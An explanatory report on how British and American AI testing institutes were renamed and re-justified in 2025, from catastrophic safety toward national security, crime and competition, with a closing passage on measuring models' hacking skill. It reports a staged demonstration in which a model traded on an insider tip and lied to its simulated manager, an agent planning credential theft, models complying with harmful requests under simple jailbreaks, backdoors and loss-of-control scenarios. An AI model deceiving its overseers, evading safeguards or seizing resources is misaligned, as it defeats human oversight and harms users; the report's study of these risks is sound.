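# How the case for government AI testing institutes moved from catastrophic risk to national security and competition in 2025

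## What the AI institutes were and how they were justified before 2025

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, mostly the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and advise on the risks those models pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and both called them safety institutes. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both governments also changed their case for the institutes to focus on cyberattacks, weapons and foreign rivals.

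In the papers of 2023 and 2024, the case for the institutes included cyber, biological and chemical misuse from the start, usually ahead of loss of human control over AI. The shift in 2025 therefore did not replace concern about loss of control with concern about misuse.

### Access without a veto

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and funded with £100 million. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a permanent institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). A week later, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) to a House of Lords committee about the Taskforce's conversion into the institute. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the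 institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need lasted. The institute counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

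The American institute, US AISI, dates from 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that it would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. A year after the order, the department reported that the institute's consortium had about 280 outside partners.

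An institute's work starts with getting access to models. Leading companies had pledged to give the British Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government wanted them to give the institute the same access. Staff then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves under given conditions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed several kinds. Automated sets of questions take the fewest resources. In red-teaming, specialists try to break the model's safeguards. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task to complete with little supervision. Uplift studies, the most demanding kind, measure how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise use, such as a search engine. The institute then reports its findings to the developer and the government, and publishes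 a selection of them.

The UK government wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed standards, testing environments and the authentication of AI-generated content among its institute's tasks, but did not list a power to stop a release.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

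A government can justify such a body by framing it around safety, security or competitiveness. The safety framing is based on the risk of serious harm from AI, whatever its source. This includes accidents, misuse (a person deliberately using AI to do harm) and loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction when people cannot readily correct or stop them). The security framing is based on threats from hostile states, criminals or terrorists who use or supply AI. The competitiveness framing is based on how an institute helps national industry compete with foreign rivals.

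The first two overlap a good deal. For example, a terrorist who gets weapons advice from a chatbot fits both. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as the prevention of harms "deliberate or accidental", so the term already covered most of what was later called security. In the same list of definitions, "AI security" meant only protecting AI systems themselves against attack and theft.

The British government also tended to name misuse before loss of control. Sunak began with chemical and biological weapons, then turned to terrorists and to criminals mounting cyberattacks, and came last to loss of control, which he confined to "the most unlikely but extreme cases". For the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and gave biological and cyber attacks as examples of misuse. UK AISI's founding list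 of test areas put help for malicious actors first and loss of control fourth. Between them came weak safeguards and a group of harms that had little to do with malicious actors, namely bias, manipulation and damage to democracy. One early British test in this group asked a model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were poorer.

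Competitiveness was a small part of the case. Sunak expected leadership in safe AI to bring jobs and investment, and in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024), Raimondo argued that "safety fosters innovation". Both expected safety to produce the growth. Despite this interest in competitiveness, Britain invited China to the summit.

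### What an argument for an institute has to prove

A justification for an AI institute may need to support three separate claims: that the hazard exists, that it is growing, and that the institute reduces it. Each can be true without the next. Burglary exists and may be rising, for example, but a state laboratory that tests locks may still prevent none of it. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another, most often when people treat rising test scores as evidence that the danger is rising, or the seriousness of a danger as evidence that the institute is useful.

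The evidence that governments cited in 2023 and 2024 also came in different kinds: expert judgement, scenarios and measurement.

### Expert judgement

The gravest claim, that AI could cause human extinction, rested on expert judgement. Sunak quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In the same passage he told his audience not to lose sleep over it and added that some experts thought it would never happen. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published for the summit, recorded the same split over loss of control. Many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others thought it was a real possibility and might be permanent. The paper also recorded disagreement about biological weapons, so the misuse half of the case did not rest on a consensus either.

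Sunak reasoned that when the biggest developers themselves warn of a danger, leaders have a duty to act. But UK government scientists noted in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) that many of those who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in the claim, and that companies need to look powerful to attract investment. The experts they consulted gave dates for such a system from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive. Testimony of this sort shows that informed people take a hazard seriously, but it can't establish how likely the hazard is.

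At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw substantial risks in both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic. The Declaration, which is often treated as evidence, shows that the signatories agreed but contains no new data about AI.

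The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew partly on intelligence and was more disciplined in its judgements. Its analysts gave their terms probability ranges ("unlikely" meant 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90%) and looked no further than 2025, so that readers could later check their forecasts. They expected AI to make cyberattacks faster and larger but thought it unlikely to automate hacking fully by then. They judged that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated terrorist attacks. Loss of control does not appear among their most significant risks. By October 2023, then, a short-term security case based partly on secret sources already existed alongside the longer-term safety case, which relied on public sources.

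### Scenarios

The government scientists wrote five scenarios for 2030 with help from more than 30 experts. One scenario combines accidents and misuse, as government policy did. In it, open-source developers combine AI systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Some agents hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks, attacks on infrastructure multiply, and by 2030 intelligence services learn of terrorist groups trying to make biological weapons with the new tools.

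The UK government stated that scenarios "are not predictions". The scientists had deliberately left out any largely benign future. They had also avoided adding new government interventions, because they wanted policymakers to try out their own. This made the scenarios useful for testing policies but poorly suited to estimating risk. The scientists concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. This weak finding may justify further investigation, but it doesn't show whether the danger is growing.

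The discussion paper argued that people could lose control of AI in two ways. They might hand over more and more decisions until taking them back became too difficult, or an AI system might itself reduce human control. The system would need a disposition to do so, either from a bad actor's instructions or from goals its makers never intended, and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The UK government acknowledged that no AI system at the time could survive and copy itself across computer networks without help, and called the risk of losing control hypothetical and hotly disputed.

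At the summit, UK AISI tried to make this less abstract with demonstrations. Researchers at Apollo Research, a testing organisation, put a language model in charge of a simulated company's share portfolio. They told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it with news of possible bankruptcy, and gave it an inside tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its simulated manager. In another demonstration, from the testing group METR, an agent instructed to steal a student's login details planned the fraud and researched its victim well, but could not finish setting up the email account. The demonstrations showed that such behaviour was possible under conditions researchers had arranged to bring it out, but UK AISI said that they were not robust evaluations and that the trading case allowed no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur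 in real use.

### The first measurements

In 2023, the case for the institutes was weakest on measurement, and governments knew it. The discussion paper acknowledged that studies of biological and chemical risk did not yet control for what a person could do with a search engine. Without that comparison, the studies could not show whether AI gave people any added ability to cause harm, known as uplift.

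UK AISI's early results, published in February 2024, only partly closed the gap. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In many cases, though, the models gave users roughly what web search gave them. They could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which search could not do, but they were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. For cyberattacks, the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits had experts score the models on separate stages of an attack, without a comparison group of people working unaided.

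A larger exercise followed in May 2024, which the institute described in a post now filed under its later name, the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It covered five models already in public use:

| What the institute tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| More than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology | Most models performed about as well as specialists with doctorates or relevant experience |
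| Hacking puzzles | The best models solved over half of those written for high-school students and few of those for university students |
| Software tasks for an unsupervised agent | Two models finished 20–40% of tasks that take an expert under an hour, and none of the long ones |
| Safeguards | Under simple attacks the models complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries |

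The safeguards result is the strongest of these because it shows directly that a protection people relied on did not work. It is easy to read too much into the chemistry and biology result. The specialists set a demanding standard, since they could search the web and take an hour per question, but on some sets only two or three of them answered each question. More important, the test compared a model with an expert. Supporting a claim about weapons requires comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't, and the institute was still running its randomised trials of that. The results on the agent tasks, which bore on loss of control, were reassuring at the time.

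Those scores are long out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported a 50% success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience. The 2024 forecast that models would become much more capable was right. Greater capability does not by itself establish the second claim, because defenders use the same models, and the institute called the balance between attack and defence an open question.

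### The state's own ignorance

One argument was strong even without this evidence. Sunak complained that only the developers were testing their models, and said they should not be "marking their own homework". Outsiders could not verify what the companies found. Annex B judged it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private-sector progress. Sunak and the founding paper also both argued that only governments could properly assess dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The case for the safety institute therefore included a security argument from the start.

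The argument holds even if the hazard turns out to be small, because learning that is also useful. It justifies a body that measures the hazard but gives no reason to think that measuring makes anyone safer. The founding papers offered the least support for this third claim, and could hardly have offered more, since no state had run such a body before. They described a mechanism in which the institute tests a model, finds a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and tells the developer and the government, one of which then acts.

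Any step in that chain can fail. A company may decline access. UK AISI did not have the capacity to test every new model. Testers may underestimate a model, a problem the UK government already called the "evaluation-capability gap". The developer may read the findings and change nothing. Timing matters most with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The UK government pointed out that such a release is permanent and that removing the safety features is relatively cheap, so a later warning is of little use. UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, but the five in its May exercise were already on the market. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model, but the published account mentions no change that any of them made in response.

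## How Britain and the United States rewrote the case in 2025

Governments still presented AI testing institutes as a safety measure in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of them in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the risks of advanced AI as global, made including countries at every level of development one of its four priorities, and mentioned no adversary. By December 2025, the American institute, the British institute and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names.

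In a few mostly short documents, the United States gave its institute new purposes, while Britain mostly kept the old ones but dropped one and added crime.

### Washington in January and February

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump's revocation order also cancelled many other Biden-era measures, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Biden's order had covered security as well as safety. According to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), it required developers of systems that posed serious risks to share their safety test results with the government before release, and directed agencies to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks.

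US AISI had followed Biden's order by two days, so Trump's repeal of the order left its future in doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the institute had about 30 staff and focused mainly on risks to public safety and national security.

On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order, little more than a page long, makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump named no hazard, rival country or institute in it. The problems he identified were existing government policies that acted as barriers and AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to review everything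 agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of dominance, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

Under Biden, an AI institute could justify its existence by finding dangers, but under the new policy it also had to show that it was not one of the barriers the policy aimed to remove.

Vice President JD Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

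He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He also said that the companies pressing hardest for safety rules often already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom such rules would benefit. British government scientists had raised a similar doubt in 2023 about companies that predicted human-level AI. The doubt is fair, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* after the speech that company leaders were still raising the alarm about catastrophic risks, even though they had little incentive to do so under the new administration.

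Vance did make a security argument. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch their own users and censor speech, and accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He warned other governments against cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, but never named China. Near the end he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot act without a person. Vance conceded that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but did not say which ones he would keep.

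Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that US AISI's staff had not been invited to Paris and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. The firings covered the whole federal government, so they are weak evidence of what the administration thought of the institute. Fortune (2025) pointed out that deep cuts to the institute would have seemed inconsistent with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks before.

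### One British announcement in four versions

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed UK AISI at the Munich Security Conference. His department issued a press release the same day, and on 24 February he wrote a letter and a formal statement to Parliament. The four texts announce the same decision and overlap heavily, but they differ in how much evidence Kyle offered and whether he mentioned loss of control.

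The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as hazards. It gives no test results and does not mention loss of control. The department announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). It ruled out work on "bias or freedom of speech". Much of the release is about growth, including a new agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

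The speech is much fuller. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed what the institute had found:

- Models had reached the level of people with doctorates on chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024.
- Every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade safeguards.
- Capabilities relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over 18 months, and further improvement was "almost certain".

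He also cited actual crimes. Fraudsters had used live deepfakes (AI-made video impersonations) on a call to steal $25 million, and reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had quadrupled in a year.

The two sets of evidence support different claims. The test results measure what models can do. They match the results the institute published in May 2024, under its old name and justification, and, like those results, do not measure uplift. The crime figures establish that the hazard exists by recording harm that has already happened, evidence the 2023 case mostly lacked. But the number of reports also depends on how hard people look, and the tools behind these crimes, such as deepfake software and image generators, are not the large general-purpose models the institute was set up to test. Kyle gave no evidence that testing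 those models would reduce fraud.

Kyle was also blunter about loss of control than Sunak had been. In the same conference speech that removed "safety" from the institute's name, he said its scientists wanted "to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The letter repeats the hazards listed in the press release and keeps one piece of the Munich evidence, the upward trend in capabilities over 18 months. Kyle gave no figures for the trend and did not list the capabilities he meant. The trend also supports concern about accidents as much as it supports the renaming, since a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong, whether or not someone is directing it.

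The letter ends with that worry. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but argued that a country putting AI into its critical infrastructure could not safely ignore them. Kyle was repeating the reasoning of 2023, that uncertainty about a grave harm justifies a body to investigate it.

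In *AI Security Institute* (2025), his statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle left out the upward trend but kept the passage about the models themselves, adding that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Members of Parliament therefore learned that loss of control was still part of the institute's job, which a journalist could not have learned from the press release.

### Demonstrable risks and adversary models

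The American changes came in stages, starting with a small change to the instructions that NIST gives outside researchers. When NIST set up a consortium around US AISI in 2023, it asked for partners with expertise in areas including "responsible AI", and hoped the group would help the community's approach to safety evolve. AP's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) reported that by April 2025 the agency had deleted its references to AI fairness, safety and responsible AI. NIST now wanted scientists to work on "reducing ideological bias", a phrase that drew on Trump's January order. It is harder to know what difference the new instruction made, because it was part of a call for partners rather than a testing programme. In May 2026 NIST also took "safety" out of the consortium's name, while restarting its task group on chemical and biological security.

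On 3 June, Lutnick turned US AISI into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", but the tasks he assigned CAISI were mostly about national security.

CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks included comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign systems and assessing the state of international competition. It would also look for backdoors (hidden functions that let an outsider control or sabotage a system) and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models. It would represent American interests against "burdensome"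 foreign regulation, and work with another part of NIST to secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick's statement contained no data and cited no test, incident or intelligence assessment to support any of these tasks.

In practice, "demonstrable" seems to have meant hazards that governments already recognised from other fields. The word suggests a requirement for evidence and does exclude speculation, but Lutnick's examples do not follow that standard. He pointed to no uplift study for biological or chemical weapons, while UK AISI's insider-trading exercise, though staged, had demonstrated misbehaviour by a model. Taken literally, his criterion could have included some misbehaviour by models and excluded some weapons risks until such studies were done. The phrase "such as" also left the list open, so CAISI had no formal bar to studying loss of control.

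A version of that worry remains in the passage on backdoors. A backdoored model acts against its users' interests, and they may not notice or be able to stop it. In this version, though, a foreign government put the behaviour there. Lutnick did not mention American models that behave badly without anyone having intended it.

*Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, an article on the federal technology news site Nextgov, compared the announcement with the plans of US AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly. In March 2024 Kelly had emphasised watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real, and reducing the risks of models. Guidance, testing and evaluation carried over to CAISI, but watermarking is not among the tasks Lutnick gave it.

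### The Action Plan's forecast

On 23 July, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. The plan's section on national security risks in frontier models, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), makes a better argument than Lutnick had. It says the most powerful systems "may pose" new risks in the near future in cyberattacks, weapons from chemical to nuclear, and new kinds of security vulnerability. Because America leads in AI, the White House argued, the dangers found in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so testing those models gives the government early warning.

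This is a forecast, made seven weeks after Lutnick had confined testing to what was demonstrable, but its mechanism can at least be checked. The argument depends on the United States staying ahead, and the warning time gets shorter as that lead shrinks. It also assumes that rival models will resemble American ones. That is plausible for general skills such as hacking but less so for anything a foreign developer adds on purpose, which is presumably why the White House also repeated the order to search adversary models for backdoors.

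Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House finally named China. The plan called for CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to help gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk.

Critics of the new direction tended to overlook the plan's proposed research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency together with CAISI. The White House acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and said that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Much of this research would also serve someone worried about loss of control, but the White House presented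 it as a way to make AI reliable enough for the military.

Some AI policy specialists were relieved. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2025) listed the section on frontier model evaluations first among the parts he welcomed. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was more measured, crediting the plan with supporting "at least some systematic evaluation" of such risks.

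### The network takes a neutral name

The last change came on 9 December 2025, when the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the network launched in San Francisco had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The ten members were the same. The government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It argued that public trust would lead people to adopt AI, which would create jobs, but did not name any hazard.

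All ten members could probably agree on measurement while disagreeing about its purpose. That disagreement shows in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of the members' talks. They agreed that testers should decide beforehand what an evaluation is for, but left open whether it needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Without one, neither a safety institute nor a security institute can use a test score to support any claim about danger.

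### The documents side by side

| Document (2025) | Hazards named | Evidence cited | China | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179, 23 January | None | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Vance in Paris, 11 February | Foreign censorship, surveillance and propaganda; theft and misuse of AI; ideological bias | Anecdotes | Not named; "authoritarian regimes" | Not mentioned |
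| British press release, 14 February | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Kyle in Munich, 14 February | The same, plus AI that undermines human control | Test results, failed safeguards, crime figures | DeepSeek, as a sign of how fast AI moves | "Catastrophic" |
| Kyle to Onwurah, 24 February | As in the press release, plus risks from models | Upward trend over 18 months, without figures; International AI Safety Report | Not named; tests of models "wherever they come from" | Risks "from the models themselves" |
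| NIST's call to researchers, as AP reported in April | Ideological bias | None reported | None reported | None reported; "safety" deleted |
| Lutnick, 3 June | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; backdoors; foreign influence | None | Not named; "adversary AI systems" | Not mentioned |
| Action Plan, 23 July | Cyberattacks; chemical to nuclear weapons; flaws in adversary models | No data on these hazards; an argument from America's lead | Named; tests for party talking points | Research on control, for use in defence |
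| Network's new name, 9 December | None | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The evidence column is the emptiest. Only Kyle offered any measurements, most of them in a speech. The documents are announcements, which seldom have footnotes, so officials may have had evidence they didn't cite. But outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the case had improved.

China appears in fewer of these documents than the talk of rivalry in 2025 would suggest. Vance warned of adversaries and authoritarian regimes in February, but the first of these American documents to name China was the Action Plan in July.

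### Where the two countries parted

Both governments continued to focus on cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and neither gave its institute power to stop a model's release. Kyle said in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and Lutnick's agreements with developers were voluntary.

The two governments treated political speech in nearly opposite ways. Kyle moved bias and free speech from the institute to other programmes in his department, explaining that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians". The United States kept bias on the agenda but changed what it meant. Biden-era officials had worried about models that treat groups of people unfairly, while the Trump administration worried about models with a political slant and gave CAISI the job of finding it in Chinese systems. American testers may therefore have to decide what counts as a party talking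 point, which is close to the sort of judgement Kyle said his scientists should not make.

The British and American cases also treat economic growth differently. Kyle argued that businesses will only use AI they can trust, so growth depends on security. Sunak and Raimondo had said much the same about safety. None of them offered evidence that government testing makes businesses more confident, but in all three arguments the institute helps the economy simply by testing well. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of serving American industry directly, by opposing foreign rules and promoting American standards. CAISI is therefore supposed to judge American and rival products impartially while acting as American industry's main contact in government and advocating for its standards, a difficulty the British institute does not have in the same form.

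Kyle hoped that the democratic world would "maintain our leadership in AI". But he told the institute to test models from every country, open or closed, because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from".

### Why the case changed

A change of government explains most of the American shift. Trump revoked the old policy on his first day, and by April NIST's instructions included language from his January order. But the move away from the word "safety" had begun earlier. In 2024, Axios noted, a committee had already passed a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. An American institute without "safety" in its name was therefore quite possible whoever won the election, but the emphasis on dominance and ideological bias came from Trump.

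Britain's change of government explains less, because Labour had been in power since July 2024. Kyle announced the renaming three days after Vance's speech, and neither Britain nor the United States had signed the Paris summit's declaration. Kyle also told Axios that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress", a comment that would have fit in Vance's speech. This suggests, but does not prove, that Britain wanted to stay in step with Washington. No public document shows that the Americans asked for the change, and the new criminal misuse team would have taken more than three days to put together.

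The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model, in January. R1 probably helped turn a general concern about China into specific instructions to test foreign models, but it can't explain the other changes. Trump signed his order within days of the release, as part of a reversal he had long promised. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek once, to illustrate how suddenly innovation arrives, and drew no security conclusion from it. CAISI's own evaluation of DeepSeek came only in the autumn, after the policy was in place.

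Industry liked the new direction. Michael Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". But approval after the fact is poor evidence that industry influenced the change, and industry's interests were mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, listed industry among the institute's supporters when it welcomed CAISI in June. Companies could reasonably want both fewer rules and a single competent office to deal with, and Lutnick offered both.

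Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the new name brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey. In a television interview reported by Brooksl, he said that after six or seven months of working with the institute, he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". If that is right, the name changed because it had been inaccurate, and no change in the world or in the evidence is needed to explain it.

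The dates suggest that better evidence did not prompt the change. The strongest test results in Kyle's speech were already public in 2024, and the institute had gathered them while it was still called a safety institute. The results are good reasons to take AI misuse seriously, but not to prefer one name over the other.

Brundage suggested a more political reason why security might last. He called it "the new safety", long neglected and in theory free of ideology, while safety had got "a bit of a bad reputation in some circles". By security he meant protecting AI models and chips from theft, as the British government had in 2023 when it used the term "AI security". Kyle used the word much more broadly, but the point about reputation still applies. An official who wanted to protect a testing body in early 2025 had good reason to call its work security, even if the work was the same.

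### Continuity or change

The institute's defenders gave roughly this account. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the British press release that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security", and Kyle promised there that its work "won't change". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly described CAISI as the old institute's "core mission under a new name", in a statement MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

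Critics saw a real break but disagreed about where it lay. *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported a move beyond existential risks towards fraud and child abuse. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, read the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Khlaaf objected on security grounds, arguing that frontier models have security flaws and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them, so putting them into defence systems may make a country less safe. Khlaaf feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would approve such systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced its agreement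 with Anthropic in the same press release as the renaming.

Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School that the American institute's new name marked a choice between two visions. One was about long-term risk and public accountability, and the other was about innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

Hogarth has the stronger argument about hazards in the British case. Weapons and cyberattacks were at the top of the list in 2023 and stayed there, and Kyle kept loss of control in three of his four texts. MLex's reading fits the press release better than the speech or the letter. But Kyle overstated the continuity when he told Parliament that these were the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The founding list of test areas included bias and damage to democracy, and the institute had tested a model's career advice for class bias.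 His promise that the work wouldn't change is also hard to reconcile with a new crime team and an explicit ban on one of the old subjects. Khlaaf's separate concern is about the quality of the tests, and none of these documents gives enough detail about methods to confirm or refute it.

Carson is right that CAISI kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which go back to Biden's order. Carvao is right about nearly everything Lutnick added to them. But Carvao slightly overstates the contrast, because the White House also backed research on control and interpretability, and US AISI was already concerned with national security before Trump returned. The clearest change is in which findings count as useful. Under the safety framing, the institute existed partly to find dangerous flaws in American models, and rivals' progress was mostly outside its remit. CAISI has to report on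 both to an administration whose stated policy is that America should dominate in AI.

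## Evidence that AI helps attackers break into computers

Cybersecurity came first on Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks, and it is the easiest of them to demonstrate. A computer can check whether a model got into a system, and nobody has to handle pathogens, as a test of biological risk might require.

Test results are only indirect evidence of a danger to the public. A model solves test tasks, and testers compare its skill with that of human hackers. Officials then assume that attackers will gain the same skill and do more harm with it. The evidence is weaker at each step. By December 2026, models could break into a simulated company network designed to resist them, but the public evidence on how much they had helped real attackers was still mostly anecdotal.

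### How testers measure hacking skill

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from hacking competitions. Testers hide a short piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to retrieve it. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers range from tasks a technically minded novice could do to tasks that require ten years of experience in the field.

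A cyber range, which is a simulated network of many computers, is closer to a real attack than a puzzle is. The model has to plan, carry out dozens of steps in order and recover when one fails. A model that is good at puzzles can still do badly in a range.

Testers also estimate how long each task would take a human expert. They use a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths to calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task it can finish with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. UK AISI took this method from METR. A horizon of one hour means that the model can do tasks that take an expert an hour, however quickly the model itself works.

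The AI Security Institute brought these measures together in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, ten months after Kyle told Onwurah of an upward trend without giving figures. The report covers more than 30 systems released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. The 50% success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks was up from under 9% in late 2023. The length of tasks models could finish without help rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

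Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, were still too hard for AI models. The institute published results for the first three of nine flags in one range, and tested each flag separately. Models increasingly reached the easiest of the three but seldom reached the other two. Government analysts had predicted in 2023 that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, and these results support that prediction.

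Outsiders can check only part of the study. The institute did not name the models and withheld the details of its most dangerous tests, which is sensible but makes the results impossible to reproduce. Many of the charts show only the best score so far, which can never fall. The study's summary defines an "apprentice" as someone with less than a year's experience, but its glossary gives one to three years, so the comparison with human skill is less precise than it sounds. The government was careful to describe the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use" in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

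### How fast the skill is growing

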